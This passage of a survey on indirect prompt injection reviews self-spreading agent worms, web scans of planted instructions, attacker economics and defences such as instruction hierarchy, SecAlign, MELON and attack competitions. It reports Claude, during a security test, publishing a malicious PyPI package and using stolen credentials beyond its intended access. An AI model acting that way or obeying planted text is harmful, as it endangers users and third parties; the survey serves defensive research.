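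The planted email contained instructions for the model to repeat the planted text in its draft and add private information from the other emails. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the attack worked in about 20% of drafts that answered a message or expanded the user's own text. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. The attack worked less often when the user supplied only a subject line, because the assistant was less likely to retrieve the planted email.

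One new assistant per five emails is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that the user sends the draft unedited and that the recipient has a similar assistant. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the stolen information is visible in the draft. It also goes to the recipient, not the attacker, so the main harm is embarrassment.

To test copying alone, the researchers simulated 50 chains of 20 assistants, with the planted email already retrieved at each step. The assistants copied the text exactly and leaked data in more than 90% of cases up to the 11th assistant. By the 20th, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.

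The first version of the paper, from March 2024, used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, and spread the instructions through images as well as text. These models are now old, but *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, released in December 2024. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still described Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email systems.

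### Prompt Infection

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that work together on one job. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing planted text, and later agents summarised and edited the result. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers compared two attack texts, only one of which told each agent to copy it. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the text without a copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying text went further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than when agents shared their whole history. With a shared history, later agents could still see the text even if one agent failed to repeat it.

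Copying also gave the agents more to do, and in data thefts involving more than three agents with a shared history, attack text without the copying instruction worked better on average. GPT-3.5 often failed through its own errors, such as doing nothing. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the attack, but also better at carrying it out once deceived.

A second experiment placed 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs. Lee and Tiwari put the harmful instructions directly into one agent's system prompt, which an outsider normally couldn't do. The instructions reached every agent by about turn 5 with 10 agents and turn 11 with 50.

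These results depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled only three at a time, and chose them partly by how important a model had rated them. The successful text also manipulated this rating. Without the manipulation, the model gave the text a low score, the agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died out after about three turns.

### Tests on newer agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They counted a trial as a success only if the victim saved the harmful text in its startup instructions, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The attacking agent could try up to three times, with up to eight messages in each conversation.

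Attacks spread further when agents passed on the original wording, either by recommending a malicious skill or by sharing a web page. In chains of up to five links, the average length was 4.8 for skills and 4.1 for web pages. It was 3.0 when each agent had to rewrite the text, because the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative each time.

Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak across 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Assuming that each agent meets five others per cycle, they estimated a reproduction number (R) of 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for MiniMax. At that contact rate, if people cleaned up only 5% of infections per cycle, about 95% of the agents would be infected even with Kimi. The projected outbreak died out when each agent met one other per cycle and people cleaned up half of all infections.

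The projection therefore depends mostly on how often agents contact each other, which the researchers assumed and did not measure. Many people's agents may rarely talk to other agents. People in real channels might also notice one agent telling another to rewrite its instructions.

In another test, reported in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) attacked three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the makers were still working on fixes. The harmful text reached three agents in a row on each framework and also crossed from one framework to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because the agents regularly checked their own task files and acted on what they found. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but Zha and Wang leave a fuller comparison of models to a later version.

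*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer. The researchers tested it in a contained network. Unlike attacks that spread from agent to agent, the program exploits flaws in its target computers and doesn't need any of them to run an agent.

### Shared repositories and public networks

Wikis and code repositories suit a Viral Agent Loop because they keep a text until someone removes it, so one agent can pass poisoned text to another even if the two never run at the same time or exchange messages. Jiang and colleagues warn that poisoned outputs could build up in such places and be retrieved later, though they cite no measurement of how often this happens. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one demonstration, AgentHopper, in which instructions for coding agents persisted in code repositories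 and spread through them.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence of attempted attacks outside the laboratory. It had more than two million registered agents within weeks of its launch in early 2026, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026). *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's check for agents and posted large amounts of spam and hidden instructions. People ran these campaigns, so the campaigns aren't evidence that agents copied the instructions to one another.

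Research summarised in *Got a Secret?* found that social engineering worked much better than prompt injection on Moltbook. Agents only sometimes objected to risky instructions.

### The Cline release

In February 2026, an attack on the coding agent Cline led to thousands of downloads of an altered package without using self-replicating text. Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort the issues that outsiders filed on GitHub, and it could run commands while doing so. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that instructions in an issue's title could therefore make Claude run an outsider's code.

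The sorting job couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of files that automated jobs reuse) with the nightly job that published new versions. Willison (2026) points out that both jobs kept their downloaded packages there under the same name. Whoever controlled the sorting job could therefore leave altered files for the nightly job, which had access to the publishing keys.

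The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't deal with it until Khan published the details on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. But while replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw.

The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Download counts don't establish how many machines were affected.

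It is unclear who was responsible. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan said he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test issues that another user account had opened by 31 January, so an attacker may have known of the flaw before Khan published it. Cline's account describes what the flaw made possible, but not the steps the intruder took.

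The altered package installed the genuine OpenClaw, and Cline found no malicious code in it. Users got an agent they hadn't asked for, but it carried no instructions for deceiving other agents. Although the attack probably began with a prompt injection, the package spread from publisher to users, as in any compromised software release.

### A malicious package from Claude

An agent can also be the supplier. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret on a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

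According to Sophos, a document in a test environment told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Claude opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the package ran on all 15 systems within an hour, and that one of the systems was a security company's malware scanner.

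The Pandex researchers had exploited missing package names in the same way, but here an agent registered the name. Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic judges that it disregarded considerable evidence that it was not. This was not a prompt injection, because no attacker had planted instructions, or a Viral Agent Loop, because a single copy of the model acted alone. Still, an agent published malware in a registry that other people's computers and agents install packages from.

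Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Whether patching can help

Changing the permissions and message channels in an agent's software can stop Morris II from spreading. Jiang and colleagues argue that it spreads because models follow the instructions it contains, not because of a software flaw, "making patching insufficient". That is true if patching means only correcting faulty code, because the attack doesn't rely on any.

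Zhang and colleagues tested two of OpenClaw's own controls with four models. The table shows the share of trials that reached each stage.

| Control | Saved in startup instructions | Payload ran | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payload but barely affected the spread, because OpenClaw edits files and sends messages through separate tools. The sandbox worked because it discarded any change to the startup instructions when the session ended. The researchers found 50 user backups and active configurations on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical.

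Zha and Wang got a different result when they removed permissions one at a time. An agent that couldn't write files no longer kept the text but could still pass it on, while one that couldn't send messages kept the text but couldn't spread it. Zhang and colleagues looked for spread in a new conversation after the attack, so their finding of zero spread with the sandbox may not rule out an agent forwarding the text in the session in which it arrives.

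Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also kept the agent from doing its normal work. A company could instead let the agent propose a wiki entry or code change and have a person approve it. Another option is taint tracking, which could block just the messages and edits that derive from untrusted text.

Warnings in the agent's instructions were less effective. The strictest set that Zhang and colleagues tried lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts per cycle, R would still be about 1.9.

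A filter can also interrupt the copying. Cohen and colleagues built one that compares each draft with the emails it draws on and warns the user if it repeats too much of any of them. The filter caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. It was less reliable on a different collection of emails, and the researchers didn't test it against attacks designed to evade it.

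A worm that reworded itself at each step might get past such a filter. In Zhang and colleagues' chains, rewording also weakened the instructions, which would help the defender. But Zha and Wang prepared texts that kept more of their effect when summarized or paraphrased, so having agents rewrite every message wouldn't reliably stop the spread.

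## Who attacks agents and what they gain

Researchers built agent worms to test whether they would work. Most other people who plant instructions for agents want practical gains, such as money, a higher search ranking or fewer bots on their website.

As a rough rule, an attack pays when

N × P × g > C + q × L

N is the number of agents the attacker tries to reach, P is the chance of success with each one, and g is the gain from each success. C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the attacker would lose if caught. These quantities vary a lot between groups of attackers.

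| Group | Cost | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | Malware, servers and fake accounts | Passwords, access keys, cryptocurrency | Prosecution, or losing the accounts |
| Sellers and job applicants | A sentence on a page they already control | More recommendations, sales or interviews | A lower search ranking, or rejection by the employer |
| Site owners | A line in the page or the server's settings | Fewer scrapers, or a way to detect them | Spoiling the answers that AI assistants give to real customers |
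| Pranksters | A few minutes | Amusement | Small, unless an agent obeys a destructive command |
| Researchers | Often weeks of work | Publications, bug bounties, or customers for their employer | Legal trouble if a test reaches other people's systems |
| State-aligned groups | Skilled staff, whom they already have | Intelligence, or malware that is harder to analyse | Public exposure |

Thieves have the most work to do, but they can automate much of it or reuse what they have. The operation behind Apiiro's fake MCP servers had 36 live projects on GitHub, according to ThreatRoundup, and a bot wrote 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to its code. GitHub had removed 17 of the projects by 26 November, but the group was still adding new ones two days later. SmartLoader, a malware operation that Straiker dates to early 2024, used fake GitHub projects to infect developers before it moved into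 skills and MCP servers. For a group like that, offering a fake skill instead of a fake program takes little extra work.

There is little public evidence of states attacking other people's agents. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that added a prompt to a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of the code. Presumably the group hoped a model with safety training would refuse to continue. This trick helps ordinary malware get past defenders, but it doesn't take over the victim's agent.

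### Planted instructions on the open web

The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

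The same phrases appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the 31,206 matches, grouping near-identical ones. About half (15,387, on 11,722 pages) were instructions meant for an AI system. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of these instructions.

Common Crawl alone had 12,075 confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments. Khodayari and colleagues also looked up copies of the pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those they could retrieve already had a planted instruction.

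The researchers grouped all 15,387 instructions by their apparent aim. Some had more than one aim, so the group counts add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect bots | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
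| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive. The distinction is unclear because the main targets of disruption included bots that copy websites. A site owner who makes a scraper collect random numbers instead of an article may only be trying to get rid of the scraper. A small share of the disruptive instructions was more dangerous, with 157 written to make a system run commands, some of them destructive.

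In recruitment, both employers and applicants can use hidden instructions. Some application forms contain them to expose applicants who use a bot. Khodayari and colleagues also found 48 instructions for employers' screening software to favour a particular candidate.

### How often models obeyed

To see whether this text had any effect, the researchers chose 100 pages, each with a different planted instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

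| Format | Model obeyed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small open models did worst, obeying 8.0% of the time on plain text. The other groups ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues think page structure helps because it shows the model that a passage is in a comment or hidden from readers. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue.

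Many pages in the two longest formats didn't fit in a model's context window, so the model couldn't follow the instructions in them. This explains only a little of the difference. Leaving out the failed trials would raise the rate for HTML source from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text.

In six cases a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are far below the 85% that Tenet Security reported for its fake error reports, probably because most of the text on the web is crude. The trials also tested only summaries. An agent that can make payments or run programs might behave differently, and its errors would do more harm.

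At eight pages in a million and a 3.9% success rate, an agent reading random pages as plain text would obey a stranger's instructions about once in three million pages. This estimate is very rough, partly because the 100 test pages weren't a random sample of all the affected pages. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker can try to get a page to the top of the search results for a particular question.

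### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because a search for known English phrases misses instructions in other languages, in images, or in text that someone has encoded or reworded. Common Crawl also has few pages that require a login, and a website could show its instructions only to agents and give the crawler a harmless page.

An effective attack may not look like an injection. Tenet's error reports looked like repair advice, and the texts in PoisonedRAG contained false claims but no commands, so a search for orders to ignore earlier instructions would find neither.

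The search terms also affected what the study found about the instructions' style. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions were written to replace the model's task outright, but so were many of the phrases they searched for. They suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting the 54 common templates. That would remove most of the known cases, but perhaps few of the dangerous ones, because careful attackers have good reason to avoid well-known wording.

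### Google's scan and the security companies' cases

In April 2026 Google reported on its search of Common Crawl, whose monthly archives each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep bots away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

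Only a few of the instructions were meant to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes some that directed an AI to collect credentials and email them to the attacker. Others were meant to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Most of the instructions seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

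Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't say how many there were, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The increase is some evidence of growing interest, though three months is a short period. Google's results broadly agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, but both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they would have missed many of the same cases.

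Security companies describe the threat in more alarming terms. In March 2026 Unit 42 wrote that attackers were actively "weaponizing" indirect injection. In its data, attackers sought to produce irrelevant output in 28.6% of cases, destroy data in 14.2%, bypass content moderation in 9.5% and make unauthorised payments in 6.2%. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of cases. It also rates severity by the instruction in the text, so a joke instruction to delete a database is rated critical even if it has no chance of working.

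Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", on a page with 24 hidden attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such attempts working against a real advertising checker.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live cases. One of them, a page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also on Unit 42's list, so the two reports aren't entirely independent evidence. Neither report says that any agent paid.

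Sewani infers from shared wording on several sites that attackers use organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition and still concluded that their data didn't show coordination. Wording can also repeat because people copy a phrase from an article. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint and the parent company of Unit 42 both sell products that block such pages, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

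Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July look more like serious fraud. The attackers first pushed their pages up the search results (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). On one page, they imitated a Python library's documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. On the other, they impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the copy as the official site.

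Zscaler tested both pages on its own agent, running it with 26 models. Four of the models made the $3 payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no genuine site to compare it with. Zscaler sells protection. Mascellino gives no figure for payments by real victims.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell prompt injection tools to one another, according to research by Proofpoint, an email security vendor. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers on closed forums were developing, refining and advertising such tools by July. Cybersecurity Dive reports a price of $150 a month for prompts hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations.

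At that price, a fraudster who took $3 from each victim would need 50 successful payments a month to cover the subscription. The tools would make more sense for stealing something valuable, such as a company's access keys. An advertisement shows that somebody hopes to find buyers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has made money with it.

Other reports of growth are harder to interpret. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) covers a big rise in "suspicious and malicious" toolsets found by ESET, an antivirus company. That category combines tools that look risky with tools built to do harm. Sophos has seen more underground advertisements since January for prompt engineers and others who can help criminals use AI, but these recruits may be wanted to write scam messages rather than to attack agents.

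### Following the money

The clearest record of attackers' income comes from the fake MCP servers that Apiiro, an application security vendor, found. Their malware replaced cryptocurrency addresses on victims' clipboards with the attackers' own. The Hacker News reports that the 23 addresses it swapped in received about $49,900 from February 2026, valued at 16 November prices, or between $5,000 and $6,000 a month. Apiiro left transfers between the attackers' own wallets out of the total.

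The $49,900 is money received, not victims' total losses. It also covers the whole operation, whose 36 live projects included trading bots and wallet tools as well as the two MCP servers. Nobody has published the servers' share, which could be tiny.

The operation probably gained more than this in other ways, since its password stealer searched about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications. Three other wallets each received just enough money to pay transaction fees and were empty within three minutes. Apiiro takes this as a sign that the attackers held the keys to those wallets, but the report gives no amount for them.

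Two skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub instead used the agent itself to earn money. One, a financial adviser with commission links, was for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore who wanted foreign financial products.

Ordinary affiliate fraud intercepts a purchase that the customer was already making. Here the agent also made the recommendation, and the user had reason to think it was impartial. Some of the advice may have been good, which makes the harm hard to measure. A user who paid slightly higher fees at a worse broker might never connect the loss to the skill.

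The other was the token scheme, in which agents pooled their users' cryptocurrency and the operator could buy first. The token's price rose with each purchase. When it went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for genuine demand, so the operator could sell to them at a profit. The agents' owners and the outside buyers could both lose money. Unit 42 refers to several confirmed launches, but it doesn't say how many agents took part or what the operator earned from either skill.

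Most of the other campaigns have no revenue figure. A stolen password has no public price until someone sells or uses it, and copied emails may be worth a lot or nothing. The $3 and $5,000 in the web cases are what the attackers asked for, not what they received.

### Why proven losses are small

In tests, agents have leaked mailboxes, run strangers' programs and made payments. The attackers earned $49,900 in about nine months, which is modest by comparison, especially since they did it without deceiving a model.

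One explanation is that conventional crime is cheaper and more reliable. A password stealer works much the same on every computer it is built for, whereas only 4 of 26 models paid when shown the fake licence page. The stealer can also rob people who don't use agents, which raises N in the formula. Accordingly, most of the malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign used agents as bait for ordinary malware.

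Attackers could also steal software developers' access keys by older methods, without writing a prompt to persuade an agent to hand them over. On 18 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. VentureBeat reports that it took access keys and looked for Claude Code's settings files. The Nx team removed the malicious version within 11 minutes, but any developer who opened a project in that time ran the stealer.

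Criminals can also use their own agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a team of them. If AI makes conventional theft easier, criminals may have less reason to attack other people's agents.

Under-reporting could also hide losses. An agent may finish its normal task after leaking a document, so its owner sees nothing wrong. If a thief uses a stolen key weeks later, investigators may record the theft without finding the text that caused the leak. Companies have little reason to publicise such an incident. The public evidence is also skewed towards cryptocurrency, because anyone can look up payments to a known wallet.

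The effect of under-reporting is hard to judge because unreported thefts can't be counted. Under-reporting wouldn't explain why the instructions researchers find when they scan public web pages are mostly crude. But those scans don't cover private email and company documents, where a thief would have more to gain and a skilled attack might go unseen.

The third explanation is that it's still early. Google argues that indirect injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that a deceived AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents now have more access and are more capable, which raises g, while criminals' own use of AI lowers C. The growth in malicious web pages and the market for injection tools fit this explanation.

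However, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack in February 2023, and nearly four years is a long time for criminals to ignore an easy source of money. The early-stage explanation is more convincing for agents that can make payments or run programs, because those became common later. It also depends on the first explanation, since thieves have little reason to switch to attacking agents while ordinary malware pays well.

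The evidence is most direct for the view that criminals find conventional crime easier than manipulating agents, since they chose it in the known campaigns. That may change if companies get better at blocking password stealers while giving their agents more money to spend. The same thieves could then make more money by planting instructions for agents to read.

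## Training and filtering against hidden instructions, and how often attacks still succeed

Thieves could earn more from planted instructions if models follow them more often. Users decide what to ask for, so developers have little control over whether an agent fetches a planted text. But they can filter out the text before it reaches the model, mark the text and train the model so that it is less likely to follow the instructions, or check each action before the agent carries it out.

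### Marking text from outside

The easiest defence to implement is to show the model which text came from outside. The software around the model puts each fetched page or email between delimiters (strings of characters that mark where the text starts and ends), and the system prompt includes an instruction to treat anything between them as information, never as a request. The software should also delete copies of the delimiter from the fetched text, or use a new random delimiter each time, so that an attacker can't fake the end of the text and put instructions after it.

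On a long page, a planted sentence may be thousands of words from the nearest delimiter. Some versions of the method therefore mark the text throughout, for example by putting an unusual character between all the words.

Any company can add these marks, because doing so doesn't require changing the model. But the marks are only more text, which the model may misinterpret. Tests by Ye and colleagues and by Tenet Security showed how weak such labels and warnings can be.

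For the same reason, marking probably wouldn't stop a self-spreading prompt such as Morris II, which spreads when the assistant copies it into an outgoing email. Delimiters around the incoming email don't prevent copying, though they may make the model less likely to follow the worm's instructions. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' OpenClaw worm. Strict warnings in the agents' instructions weakened that worm but probably wouldn't have stopped it.

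### Training a model to give outside text less authority

In 2024 OpenAI researchers described a way to train a model to rank its sources, called the instruction hierarchy, with the system prompt at the top and the output of tools at the bottom. The training works roughly as follows:

1. The developers take an ordinary task, such as finding a hotel, together with a good answer.
2. They insert a conflicting instruction into lower-ranking text, such as a web page the agent reads.
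3. They train the model to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instruction.
4. They add examples in which a user's request fits with the system prompt, and train the model to follow it.

Without the last step, the model might learn to ignore reasonable requests from users. Deciding how the model should treat web pages is harder, because a model that never acted on fetched text would be safer but couldn't follow a page's installation instructions for its user.

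SecAlign uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers. The developers again put an unrelated instruction in the data. The preferred answer, y₊, does what the user asked, and the rejected answer, y₋, does what the inserted instruction asked. A program can generate these pairs, so nobody has to label them by hand. Training then tries to minimise

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

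Here x is the prompt, including the inserted instruction. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model sticks to its original behaviour. L falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected answer becomes less likely.

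Neither method gives the model a separate channel for commands. The model learns from examples to ignore hidden commands, so an attack unlike those examples may still work. This training also doesn't help against planted falsehoods like those in PoisonedRAG.

### Filtering what the model reads

The software can split each fetched page or email into pieces and pass them to an input classifier, which scores how likely each piece is to contain an injection. If a score is above a threshold, the software deletes that piece, drops the page or asks the user what to do. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

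On the open web, as in a skills registry, false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million pages and catch about eight real cases at most. The ratio would be better for a mailbox that attackers are targeting.

A classifier also checks only the material it receives, so one that reads only web pages won't notice malicious code in a skill. Chu argues more generally that a control on one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. Chu sorted published work into 28 combinations of layer and timescale and found no published defence for seven of them, including three with documented attacks. One person did the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain.

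### Checking actions against the user's task

Task Shield, a defence from 2024, checks whether an agent's next step serves the user's request. It extracts the goals from the user's messages, then uses a language model to rate how much each later instruction or tool call contributes to them. If a step contributes too little, Task Shield sends the agent an explanation and prompts it to reconsider.

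MELON, from 2025, runs the model twice and compares the results:

1. The agent reads the user's request and the fetched text as usual, and proposes its tool calls.
2. The software gives the model the same fetched text but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the text.
3. If both runs propose nearly the same call, MELON treats the call as the result of an attack, because it didn't depend on what the user wanted.

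Suppose a user asks the travel agent to compare hotels, and a page contains an instruction to email the employee's itinerary to a stranger. A model that follows the instruction would probably propose the email in both runs, so MELON would block it. Task Shield should also reject the email, because sending it doesn't help compare hotels.

The extra run roughly doubles the model's work. It can also cause false alarms when a user has asked the agent to carry out the requests in a document, because the neutral run may propose the same legitimate actions.

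Both defences are weaker when the attack stays within the user's task. If the user wants a hotel in Berlin and a page leads the agent to book the wrong one, the booking still appears to serve the request. In MELON's neutral run, the agent has no reason to book anything, so it may not make the matching call that would trigger an alarm.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, are widely used tests of these defences. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications, such as email and banking, and plants an attacker's instructions in the results its tools return. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. A test needs both measures because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack without being useful.

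InjecAgent gives the agent a prepared tool result containing a planted instruction and checks which tools the agent calls next. It separates attacks that harm the user directly from those that steal data.

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers compare models on the same cases. However, a defence can score well by recognising the wording of those attacks, and an attacker who knows about the defence can word an attack differently. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a specific defence, therefore give better evidence of how it would hold up against a determined opponent.

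Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that adaptive testing has defeated many published defences, including some that had reported a 0% attack success rate. AgentDojo is designed to let researchers add new attacks, so the weakness lies mainly in relying on the attacks supplied with it.

Developers also use fixed tests in their system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested robustness to "known" prompt injection attacks. For a separate jailbreak test, it removed the prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, already handled safely, because they would have made the test too easy to show much difference between models.

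Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare because they depend on the attackers' skill and how long they keep trying. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks while isolating individual variables. This could help separate a model's own weaknesses from those of the test set-up. A public competition doesn't separate them, but it can draw on far more attackers.

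### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, ran such a competition with $40,000 in prizes and sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. According to the results published in March 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools (18), wrote code (15) or operated a computer through screenshots (8). Each began with a prepared conversation in which the user had made an ordinary request. The participant could fill in one blank in the outside material, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. The agent then had one turn and could call tools several times during it.

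In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on several criteria, always including whether the answer hid the attack from the user. All the scores had to be above 7. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round. Participants attacked Gemini successfully in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus in 13. They saw randomly assigned pseudonyms instead of the models' names, which made it harder to favour or avoid a particular company.

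Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely, because they came from real coding sessions.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31 that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. They conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than the models' general ability.

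Participants in the competition also found successful attacks against Meta's SecAlign-70B, one of a group of open-weight models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. The competition didn't test the same model without SecAlign training, so its results don't show how much the training helped.

The results are another reason not to rely on marking alone. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of any strategy, at 4.3%. The Claude and GPT models were also relatively vulnerable to text that imitated delimiters and other formatting. One participant's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes.

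### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use.

The participants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see how the agent responded before trying again. A real attacker usually has to guess what the user asked and which tools the agent has. The organisers also asked vendors that run filters by default to turn them off.

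The competition's success rates are averages over everyone's attempts, including experiments and attempts by beginners, so they aren't an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve. A small number of skilled participants had a large influence on the results, and an expert who concentrated on one model might succeed more often. The competition also left out attacks that take several turns.

The headline rates exclude many attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but its final answer failed the second check. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the check in about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the answer passed in 23.7% of such cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The excluded attacks may still be useful to an attacker who, for example, wants to steal a password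 and doesn't care if the victim finds out afterwards.

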